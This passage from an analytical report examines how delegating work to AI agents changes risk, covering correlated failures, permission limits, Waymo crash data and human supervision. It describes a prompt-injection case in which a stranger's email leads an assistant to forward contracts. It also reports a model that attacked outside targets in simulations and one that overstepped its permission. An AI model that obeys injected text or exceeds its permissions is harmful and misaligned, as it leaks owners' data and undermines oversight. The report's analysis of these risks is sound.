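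Zhao's analysis used pairs of attempts and found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate in any model. For the five strongest models in the older of METR's two data releases, the results suggested a rising rate. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. A rising rate could mean that agents' mistakes build up, or only that tasks which take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for agents. The conclusion also requires repeated attempts to be independent, which Zhao could not verify. It is still unclear whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works.

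This uncertainty matters most for high-stakes tasks, which people would want to delegate only at success rates of 99% or more. METR says it has too few tasks to measure horizons confidently even at 95%. Ord compares two curves that fit the existing data about equally well, and one gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the other.

### From failed tasks to harm

Time horizons are calculated from failures, many of which are harmless. An agent that gives up after ten minutes and reports the problem has failed the task but done little harm. An agent can also do damage while completing a task. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of damaging something unrelated, an agent that succeeds after 1,000 actions has about a 10% chance of having caused such damage at least once.

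Length also affects how much work people lose before they notice a failure. Under Ord's constant failure rate, the agent with an eight-hour horizon has a 50% chance of failing an eight-hour job. If staff check only at the end, the expected loss is four hours of work. If they divide the job into eight one-hour parts and check each one, the agent has an 8.3% chance of failing each part, and the expected loss over the whole job is about 40 minutes. That is about a sixth of the loss for the same amount of work, but staff have to check eight times instead of once.

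### Many deployments with one fault

The expected-harm sum is correct whether or not failures occur together, but it does not show how bad the worst month could be. Suppose a thousand shops each use an agent with a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is one in either of these cases:

| | Independent failures | One fault shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
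| Chance of one to four failures | 63% | 0 |
| Chance of five or more failures | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Most failures that are at all likely | About six | 1,000 |

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when a shared cause makes all the agents fail together. This can happen if they run the same model, receive the same faulty update, rely on the same outside service or read the same malicious message. Most days have fewer failures than they would if the agents failed independently, so the safety record looks better until a shared failure occurs.

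Failures need not be perfectly linked for this to matter. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two of *n* deployments, the variance of the number of failures is

$$np(1-p)\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big]$$

With a thousand deployments, a 1% correlation between failures makes the variance 11 times as large as it would be if failures were independent. A 100% correlation makes it a thousand times as large.

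The average cost of a failure can also rise when many happen at once. If one shop's payment system goes down, its customers can shop next door, but if every shop's system goes down, people may be unable to buy food. Suppose that *k* failures on the same day cost $1,000 × *k*², so that ten failures cost a hundred times as much as one. The expected daily cost is then about $2,000 if failures are independent and $1 million if all the shops share one fault, though the average number of failures is the same. The simple sum doesn't capture this difference because it gives every failure a fixed cost. A society can usually absorb frequent small losses, so the risk of catastrophe depends on the rare days with very large ones.

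Tomašev and colleagues warn that delegating to too few kinds of agent makes failures more correlated, and that very efficient networks without spare capacity can be brittle, but they give no measurements. Using models from several companies should help, but less than if their errors were independent, since the medical genetics study described earlier found different model families giving identical wrong answers.

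Hägele and colleagues found that agents' errors vary more from run to run on long tasks. This randomness offers some protection because it makes copies of an agent less likely to fail together, whereas a consistent mistake will appear in every copy that meets the same conditions.

Harm can also build up without any apparent failure. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Each recommendation affected one home, and a landlord reviewing it would probably have seen nothing wrong. If the evidence is right, the harm came from many landlords delegating the same decision to the same system.

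### Access that is dangerous in combination

Mitchell and colleagues point out that operations that seem safe individually can be harmful together. A common example is an office assistant that can read private files, receive messages from outsiders and send messages. Because language models take in instructions and ordinary text in the same way, a stranger can email it an instruction to forward the company's contracts, and the assistant may carry it out.

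| Access | What the stranger's email could achieve |
|---|---|
| Private files and sending, but no outside messages | Nothing, because it never reaches the assistant |
| Private files and outside messages, but no sending | It could mislead the assistant, which can't send the files out |
| Outside messages and sending, but no private files | It could make the assistant send spam, but not contracts |
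| All three | It could make the assistant send the contracts to the stranger |

Security researchers call a version of this problem the "confused deputy", a program with legitimate access that an outsider tricks into misusing that access. Because the assistant is allowed to take every step, the outsider doesn't have to break into it or steal a password.

A company that approves permissions one at a time would miss the danger of combining them, and checking combinations soon becomes impractical. Five permissions form ten pairs and ten groups of three, while twenty form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Most combinations are harmless, but their number grows much faster than the number of permissions. An agent that does more kinds of work usually needs more kinds of access, so the variety of delegated tasks affects risk more than the expected-harm sum suggests.

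There is less evidence on how often dangerous combinations cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated exercises, described earlier, provide one related measurement. GPT-6 Astra had both hacking tools and internet access, and it attacked outside targets in 12% of runs. It couldn't have reached those targets without the connection. However, the institute varied the model's instructions, not its permissions, so the result doesn't show how much the combination added to the risk.

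### Agents that delegate to other agents

An agent may divide its task and pass parts to other agents, which can do the same. Tomašev and colleagues describe a chain in which agent A delegates to B, and B delegates to C. Each handover may lose part of the original instruction. If each handover preserves the user's meaning 98% of the time, five in a row preserve it about 90% of the time.

Tomašev and colleagues worry that in long delegation chains, each agent will pass on any request that breaks no explicit rule, even if the context should raise doubts. Suppose a manager tells agent A to refund customers whose parcels never arrived. A asks agent B to process the open refund requests, and B asks agent C to pay everyone on a list. Paying people on a list is an ordinary request, so C has no reason to refuse, and it pays some customers who did receive their parcels.

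Chains of delegation also make it harder to find out what went wrong. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A may not see C's work directly and may rely on B's report. A then has to trust both C's work and B's ability to check it. Tomašev and colleagues note that one failure can also spread if it causes many tasks to move to other agents at once and overwhelms them.

Dangerous combinations of access can also form across a chain of agents. One agent may read outside messages and summarize them in a shared document, while another reads that document, opens private files and sends emails. Neither agent has all three kinds of access, but a stranger's instruction could pass from the first to the second through the document. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that an agent pass on only the access a subtask needs, which limits the damage the receiving agent can do but doesn't remove this route.

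Adding an agent to a chain doesn't always increase risk, because the agent may check the others' work and catch their mistakes. It is less likely to catch them if it is a copy of the model it is checking, since it may make the same ones.

### When wider delegation raises risk

If nothing else changes, handing an agent more tasks can't lower the expected harm from its mistakes, because the total is a sum over tasks and each task adds zero or more. In this narrow sense, the delegation claim is true almost by definition. But people usually delegate more when they get a better agent, so the number of tasks and the quality of the agent change together.

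Suppose the office agent's successor fails half as often at everything. If the company then delegates 30,000 email drafts instead of 10,000, the successor does nearly three times as many tasks, but the expected loss falls from $11,500 to $6,250. If the company instead keeps the emails at 10,000 and delegates 30 database changes, the successor does only 20 more tasks, but the expected loss rises to $15,750. For any one type of task, risk rises when the number of tasks multiplied by the cost of a failure grows faster than the failure rate falls.

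The claim is therefore strongest when people give an agent authority over things that are hard to restore, when they let it work longer between checks, when many organisations rely on the same model, or when a new permission combines dangerously with those the agent already has. It is weak when the added work is easy to redo and needs no new access. Mitchell and colleagues' claim that risk grows as users cede more control holds in the first group of cases but is too general for the second. For example, it doesn't fit the agent described by Feng and colleagues that runs all day but can only use a calculator.

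The sum also counts only the agent's own failures. Without the agent, someone or something else would have done the work, perhaps with more mistakes, so the harm the agent causes can rise while total harm falls.

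## Cases in which delegation lowers risk, and the limits that make it so

The net effect of delegation is the system's expected harm minus that of whoever did the work before. If *n* tasks pass from an old performer to a new one, and *p* and *c* are again the chance and average cost of a failure, then

$$\text{change in expected harm} = n\,(p_{\text{new}}\,c_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}\,c_{\text{old}})$$

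A negative result means that delegation reduced the expected harm. The office agent described earlier costs its company an expected $1,000 a month in mistaken refunds. If the clerks who used to pay those refunds got 2% of them wrong, at the same $200 each, their mistakes cost $4,000 a month, so delegation saves $3,000 a month. But if the agent also starts sending small goodwill payments that no clerk had time for, every mistake in those payments is a new loss, because there were no earlier clerks' mistakes to offset it.

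Offices rarely count their clerks' mistakes, so the failure rate before delegation is hard to find. Driving is an exception, because police record crashes and governments estimate how far people drive.

### The record of driverless cars

The best-measured case is Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares the crashes it must report to the federal road safety regulator with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas, and counts both regardless of fault.

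| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from a simple Poisson calculation that treats the human crash rate as exact, so they don't account for any error in that rate.

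Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars did best at junctions, where they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, 96% fewer than the 404 or so that human drivers would have had. They did least well in rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, an earlier peer-reviewed study covering 56.7 million miles, also found a 96% reduction at junctions, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

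Waymo has an interest in these results, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, has made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint. The researchers read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a well-known company's name. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, with an interval of 60% to 75%, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The researchers judged the crashes themselves but relied on Waymo for the mileage and the descriptions.

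### Objections to the comparison

The estimated safety benefit of Waymo's cars depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues make neither adjustment, but they also leave out many of Waymo's minor crashes. The reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco is 90% by Waymo's method and 76% by theirs, so the choice of method changes the size of the benefit more than its direction. For all reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues found reductions ranging from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this figure is based on two crashes.

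Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo defends this by saying that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. That is the right comparison for the net effect of delegation, but a robotaxi may replace a sober professional driver, and Waymo says no public data are good enough for a comparison with taxis. Human drivers also use older cars. To account for this, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared injury claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

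Some of the benefit comes from cars driving with no one inside. In 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the Waymo car was empty, so fewer people could be hurt. But Waymo points out that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as crashes that caused injuries.

The comparisons cover only ordinary streets in cities with little snow. Waymo has too few motorway miles for a separate result, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that have already been mapped. The result doesn't extend to other companies, since none of them publishes full mileage figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash that all driverless operators have, but without mileage it can't show how often they happen. The president of the IIHS called the cars safer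 than human drivers "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

A Waymo car can also request information from a human agent when it encounters something unusual. An outside audit found that this arrangement follows industry practice and that the cars count as autonomous. But the crash rates measure how the cars perform with remote staff, so they can't be used to determine how the cars would perform alone.

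Fatal crashes are too rare to show much about whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, there would be about 1.1 in Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet with the human rate would have had about a one in three chance of the same result. Waymo includes deaths in its figure for serious injuries and says it hasn't driven far enough to report deaths separately.

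Cheap robotaxis may add journeys as well as replace them, which Teoh and colleagues say could reduce or reverse the safety benefit. If Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 82% lower, its cars would have to drive more than about 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile they replaced to raise the total number of injury crashes. That much extra traffic is unlikely, so the case for a net reduction in injuries on these streets is strong.

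### Why office work is harder to compare

A driverless taxi does one kind of job repeatedly, so even uncommon failures soon happen often enough to measure. Crashes are usually obvious at once, and companies have to report them. A car can only hit things near it, and in an unclear situation it can usually slow down or stop, though stopping in traffic has its own dangers. Waymo's engineers can check whether the whole service crashes less often than human drivers do, so they don't have to predict every turn of the wheel.

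An agent working on a computer may get a different job every hour. A wrong figure in a report may do no harm until someone acts on it months later, and by then nobody may trace the loss to the agent. The agent may have access to thousands of accounts at once, and stopping it halfway through a database change can be worse than letting it finish. No record comparable to police crash reports shows how often people made the same mistakes. Delegating such work may well reduce harm, but a company will find it much harder to show that it has.

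### Whether organisations can keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a more general case for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that organisations decide how much power to give an AI system, however capable it is, and can control it with methods engineers already use for other machines, such as monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs. None of these methods requires predicting each of the system's actions. A bank doesn't know everything a new cashier will do, but it can decide how much cash to leave in the drawer. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect poorly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to make commercial sense.

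The history of driverless cars gives them some support. Teoh and colleagues recall that an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and that a car run by Waymo's rival Cruise later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Each crash ended the programme of the company involved. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model overstepped its permission.

However, many people argue that competition pushes companies to give AI systems authority before anyone has shown they are reliable. Suppose an insurer uses an agent to decide claims. Having a person check a decision costs $3 and catches every mistake. Without the check, 1% of decisions are wrong and each mistake does $500 of damage, an average of $5 per decision. If the insurer pays for all the damage, the check is worth its cost. But if customers bear $400 of each $500, the insurer expects to lose only $1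 per decision without the check, so skipping it saves $2. A rival that skips it can then offer lower prices, and a careful insurer may have to do the same or lose business.

Whether delegation lowers risk depends mainly on who bears the losses from a failure and how soon they find out. A car crash is public, and regulators can take the operator off the road, so the operator has a strong reason to be careful. An unfair decision on an insurance claim may be known only to the insurer and one customer. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore most convincing where the organisation that grants the authority also bears the losses. It also depends on the limits holding, which is less certain for a model that looks for ways around them.

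### Operating conditions

One way to keep control is to use a system only where its designers can predict that it will succeed. The procedure has four steps:

1. The designers test the system across the conditions that might affect it, such as weather and type of road.
2. They mark out the conditions in which it fails rarely enough.
3. Before and during each job, something checks that those conditions hold.
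4. If they stop holding, the system stops or hands the job to a person.

Waymo's vehicles are an example. Engineers class them as "Level 4", which means the car does all the driving, but only within stated conditions.

The method fails if the designers overlook a condition that matters. School buses are common within Waymo's boundaries, yet some of its cars drove past buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to correct the software. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the federal regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the correction had worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. A system can therefore perform very well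 on average and still fail repeatedly in one uncommon situation, and its designers can wrongly believe they have fixed it.

The check in the third step can fail too. The Albanian news site Albeu reported in *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026) that Waymo recalled cars in June 2026 over a fault that let them enter closed roadworks. In November, California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo's cars from the state's motorways after some had driven into closed stretches. The ban narrowed the cars' operating conditions, but only after failures had shown where the limit should have been.

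In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) recommend starting office agents on work that is frequent, easy to check and limited in the damage it can do. They would keep agents away from large payments, legal commitments and decisions about hiring or pay. This boundary is harder to apply than one drawn on a map, because an agent that answers routine customer emails will sooner or later receive one that threatens legal action, and it has to distinguish that email from the rest.

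### Reject rules

Under a reject rule, a predictor estimates the chance that the system will fail at each task, and a person handles the tasks where that chance is too high. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a team that uses language models to tidy data, but only on items where the team expects the output to be correct.

Suppose an agent would fail at 100 of 1,000 tasks. The predictor sends 150 tasks to a person, including 80 that the agent would have failed. The agent does the other 850 and fails at 20, so its failure rate is 2.4% instead of 10%. However, the person also has to do 70 tasks that the agent would have got right.

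The improvement depends on how well the predictor distinguishes failures from successes. In each row of the table, the person still receives 150 tasks.

| Predictor | Failures sent to the person | Failures left with the agent | Agent's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80 | 20 | 2.4% |
| Mediocre | 50 | 50 | 5.9% |
| No better than chance | 15 | 85 | 10% |
| Worse than chance | 5 | 95 | 11.2% |

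If the predictor is useless, the agent is no more reliable than before. The company has moved 15% of the work back to people, and may feel safer because someone is reviewing the "difficult" tasks. A predictor can even be worse than chance if the agent is most confident when it has misunderstood the job. This is a practical worry because newer agents are not clearly better at telling their successes from their failures on open-ended tasks.

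The person can also fail, especially if the tasks that are hard for the agent are also hard for people. If the person gets 20% of the 150 tasks wrong, that adds 30 failures to the agent's 20, for a total of 50. This is half the original number but well above the 20 that would appear in the agent's own record.

The company also has to choose a threshold. If a person costs $10 per task and never fails, the company should send a task to the person whenever the agent's chance of failure times the cost of a failure exceeds $10. For a $200 mistake, the threshold is 5%, which a predictor with a reasonable amount of data can estimate. For a $500,000 mistake, it is 0.002%. By the rule of three, confirming a failure rate that low would take about 150,000 tasks without a failure. A reject rule is therefore useful for frequent, moderately expensive mistakes, but for very costly ones the company might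 as well send every task to a person or remove the agent's ability to make the mistake.

### Permission limits

A permission limit is meant to remove that ability. The owner lists what the agent may do, which records it may access and how much it may spend. Separate software then checks each request and refuses anything not on the list. This kind of limit depends less on prediction than the other two. If an agent can spend at most $500 in total, its purchases can't cost the owner more than that, whether it misreads the instructions, follows a stranger's email or does something nobody imagined.

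A limit of $500 per purchase still allows an agent to lose $500,000 in a thousand purchases. A spending limit doesn't keep an agent from leaking a document or sending a customer an insulting letter. Permissions that are harmless individually can be dangerous together. Tight limits also prevent useful work, so users have a reason to loosen them.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, argue that many existing limits are weak. A user can give an agent credit card details and tell it to stay within a budget, but this works only if the agent obeys. They propose a digital credential that the agent would show to each service it uses. The service could then verify that it is dealing with an agent, and check who the agent is acting for and what that person has allowed. For example, a travel site, rather than the agent, would store the card details,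 and the site would refuse any booking above the user's limit.

The credential could also state what the agent cannot do. South and colleagues imagine a medical agent that can read only text but logs in with a doctor's ordinary password. The website gives it a patient's full record, including a video, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the agent had instead used a credential that stated this limitation, the website could have requested that a person review the video.

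Permission can also go out of date while an agent works. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent that gets an order approved and queues it. Before the order reaches the market, prices become so unstable that the tests that justified the agent's trading limit no longer apply. Ordinary software might still send the order because it had been approved. Shajari proposes marking each approval with the current version number of the agent's authority, which changes whenever that authority changes. If an order were approved under version 41 and the current version were 42, the last checkpoint before the market would reject it, and the agent would have to ask again. Any important action that the current rules do not expressly permit would also be refused.

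### Whether companies use such limits

There is much less evidence about limits on agents than about driverless cars. Shajari tested his system in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker, where it rejected outdated orders as intended. He says this shows the software works in one setting but doesn't guarantee it would prevent harm elsewhere.

Koch and Wellbrock cite a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 68% of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. This suggests that many agents use accounts intended for people. A company that can't tell which actions an agent took can't easily give agents narrower permissions than staff or count their failures separately. However, the survey relies on self-reports and does not measure how often the confusion leads to harm.

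Other evidence suggests that some companies do limit what they delegate. Koch and Wellbrock also cite research by Apostolou and colleagues, who found that some companies had not put their advanced experimental agents into everyday use because they could not reliably check the output. In many of these settings, people trusted only human checks. ExxonMobil similarly gave an agent less freedom than its ability rating allowed.

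These examples support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organisations can choose how much authority to grant, but they do not show that most of them choose well or that the limits reduce losses. To make a comparison like Waymo's, a company would have to publish how many tasks its agents did, how many failures got past the limits and what losses those failures caused, along with the same figures for the people who previously did the work.

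## What delegation does to human supervision and to designers' own knowledge

Approval steps, reject rules and cut-off switches rely on a person who can notice a failure and deal with it. Delegation gradually weakens that ability, because someone who used to do a job and now watches an agent do it gets less practice and has less reason to pay attention.

### The ironies of automation

This problem predates AI agents. Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants where operators monitor an automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. To take over, they need the manual skill to steady the process and the knowledge to work out what has failed. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with as few actions as possible, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. Operators lose such skills when they don't use them, so after years of successful automation, an experienced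 operator can perform much like an inexperienced one.

Bainbridge also saw an irony in designers who automate a job because they think people are unreliable. In a passage that Inner Airmanship (2018) quotes, she points out that designers make mistakes too, and that they leave people with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from watching to controlling, which they may not have in an emergency.

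Suppose a team repairs 1,000 computer faults a month. It fixes 98% of the 900 routine faults and 70% of the 100 hard ones, or about 95% overall. If an agent takes over the routine faults, the team's success rate immediately drops to 70%, though nobody has become worse at the job. The team's skill may decline later if people had learned how the system works by fixing routine faults. If its success on hard faults slips to 60%, ten more of them go unfixed each month. The agent may still reduce the total number of unfixed faults. If it leaves five routine faults unfixed where the team left 18, the total falls from 48 to 45, but 40 of those are hard faults, up from 30, and hard faults probably cost more when left unfixed.

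Lapses of attention work in a similar way. If an agent fails on 20% of jobs and its supervisor misses one failure in ten, 2% of all jobs go wrong unnoticed. If a better agent fails on only 2% of jobs, boredom may lead the supervisor to miss half the failures, but then only 1% of jobs go wrong unnoticed. The supervisor would have to miss every failure for that rate to return to 2%. Inattention is therefore more dangerous when the company also gives the better agent work where failures do more harm.

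### Evidence for and against the trade-off

The more a system does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they cope when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a meta-analysis that several of them published in 2014, covering 18 experiments, and report that it supported this pattern. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of a system by how much it automated and compared that ranking with people's performance.

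When the automation worked, the average rank correlation between how much a system did and performance was 0.51. When it broke down and people had to do the task themselves, the correlation was −0.34. People also tended to know less about the situation when a system did more. The trade-off was strongest where automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do, which is the step a company takes when it replaces a chatbot with an agent. Because the analysis used rankings, it shows how consistently performance declined but not by how much.

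Jamieson and Skraaning note in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of those 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured how people performed after the automation failed, and it found no effect. They argue that results from students with a few hours of training are weak evidence about complex work.

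Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then ran their own test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed nuclear power crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a plant. More automation improved the crews' awareness of the situation, the opposite of what was predicted. The expected decline in performance during failures did not appear either.

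Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested a different kind of failure. A valve broke, but the software that helped the crews run their procedures kept working, and would naturally make the broken valve easier to manage. The awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings mattered, but an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a real effect. Operators did report feeling more out of touch with the process as automation increased, which fits the lumberjack effect.

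The reply is convincing about the experiment, but it doesn't show whether professionals, like students, cope worse when a system that was choosing actions for them fails. Nobody has shown this clearly. Research on partly automated cars has not settled the matter either. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on drivers' workload and attention as mixed. People who supervise AI agents fall between the two groups. Software developers are as skilled at their job as nuclear operators are at theirs, but nuclear crews rehearse emergencies, and most developers have probably never practised for an agent's failure.

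An agent can also make it harder for a person to take over by trying to help. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) considers a proposal that agents should respond first when a company's computer systems break down, and call a person only when they are stuck. He expects this to work in many cases, but worries about faults that an agent wrongly believes it can fix. The agent could make several changes that each add to the problem. The person who finally arrives would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent did, perhaps while the agent is still making changes. Hochstein offers no data for this forecast, but it does show why a rule that an agent should ask for help when stuck depends on the agent knowing that it is stuck.

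### How people supervise agents now

The most detailed figures on supervision come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. The share of sessions on full automatic approval rises from 20% among new users to over 40% among people who have used the agent for about 750 sessions.

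Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from the user's message to the agent's next stop, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or correct a mistake.

Anthropic's explanation is that people stop checking every step and instead monitor the work as a whole. This is plausible, and it suggests that experienced users haven't stopped paying attention, as the lumberjack effect might predict. But they may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many mistakes people fail to catch. A user who corrects the agent's style nine times in a hundred turns may still miss the turn in which it deletes a backup.

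Anthropic also analysed nearly a million individual tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in about 73% of them. That share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, where mistakes are harder to spot. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

That is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. If they were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 tool calls would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. In practice they probably cluster in certain jobs, and many are harmless, since Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible.

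The agent does some of the supervising itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In about a third of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before an action. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments. Agents can't reliably tell their failures from their successes, so a user who waits to be asked may never hear about the worst mistakes.

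All these figures come from one company, Anthropic, which sells the agents. Claude made the classifications, and when staff checked a sample, they found it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. Anthropic also can't see checks that its customers make later. Nearly half the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can run the code to see if it works. Lawyers can't test a contract this way, so supervision may develop differently in other fields.

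People now spend a lot of time in this role. In a newer study of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week.

### Twice as much code to review

In most software companies, a colleague must read and approve a developer's change before it is merged into the shared code. If the change turns out to be faulty, someone can restore the earlier code. AI agents make it much faster to write changes without making colleagues any faster at reading them.

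He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Their data covered 196,212 changes by 802 developers. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI.

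The number of people who reviewed changes also grew, but only by half, so each had about twice as many changes to review. The company filled much of the gap with automatic reviewers.

| Share of changes with | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages are shares of a larger total, because the company as a whole was submitting 3.1 times as many changes as before. People were doing more reviewing but not keeping up with the increase. About 1.7 times as many changes got a written comment from a person, and about nine times as many got no human review at all.

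Yet the company's simple measures of quality barely moved. Developers merged 85% of changes, compared with 91% earlier, and the share of changes that reverted earlier work fell slightly. The missing human reviews may not have been catching much. Reviewers had always approved about half of all changes without a written comment, and an automatic reviewer may catch as many faults as a tired colleague. Developers who merged AI-written code were also no more likely to submit a repair than a new feature in the following two weeks.

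The other reading is that the measures depend on people noticing faults. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty and staff discover 40% of the faults, so they revert 2% of changes. If 10% are faulty but staff who no longer read the code discover only 20% of the faults, they still revert 2%. The merge rate has the same weakness, because more lenient reviewers approve more changes. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. They claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality, which their figures support. The company also gave its staff unlimited AI tools and encouraged experiments, so other companies may have benefited less from the change.

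Other evidence on review is mixed. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined leading open-source AI projects and found that people wrote fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grew. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that changes from four of the five agents it covers received more comments on average than changes by people. Developers also merged the agents' changes faster, perhaps because they gave some agents simpler jobs. Both findings about comments could be true if the changes are large, because a large change can receive many comments but few per line.

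Code review is also meant to teach colleagues how the system works. An automatic reviewer that found every fault would fully replace human review as quality control, but staff would learn nothing from it unless they read its comments.

### Fading skills and unclear responsibility

Bodkin and colleagues cite some direct evidence that relying on AI weakens understanding. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they weren't significantly faster. These developers were learning something new, so the experiments don't show that experts forget what they already know.

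In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) tried to map the risks of agents across a wide range of jobs. They gave a language model descriptions of 2,078 work tasks and had it write 8,356 short scenarios of what could go wrong. Mistakes by the agent made up 31% of the scenarios, and the loss of workers' abilities made up 21%. Most scenarios about lost abilities described people who stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. In 97% of them, the agent helped the worker rather than replacing the worker.

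That last figure is partly a matter of logic, because a worker whom an agent has replaced can no longer lose skills on the job. But it is still a useful warning to companies that assume keeping a person involved makes the work safe. The scenarios also include systems that spread responsibility so widely that workers can no longer understand or contest a decision. For example, an employee may approve a loan because the agent recommended it, while the agent's owner assumes that the employee checked the application. Neither of them has examined it, and each can blame the other.

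The percentages measure how often a language model listed a risk after researchers had instructed it to consider problems between people and agents. They are not accident rates. La Malfa and colleagues asked 45 workers to rate the plausibility of a sample of the scenarios, and the average rating was 4.03 out of 5. Plausible risks can still be rare, though, and harms like gradual loss of skill seldom appear in incident records.

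### Designers who delegate the making of AI

AI developers use agents heavily themselves. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026.

Anthropic also estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. Leading means that Claude does most of a task from beginning to end after a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't require the person to understand the result. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, so the 26% depends on Claude's judgment of its own contribution.

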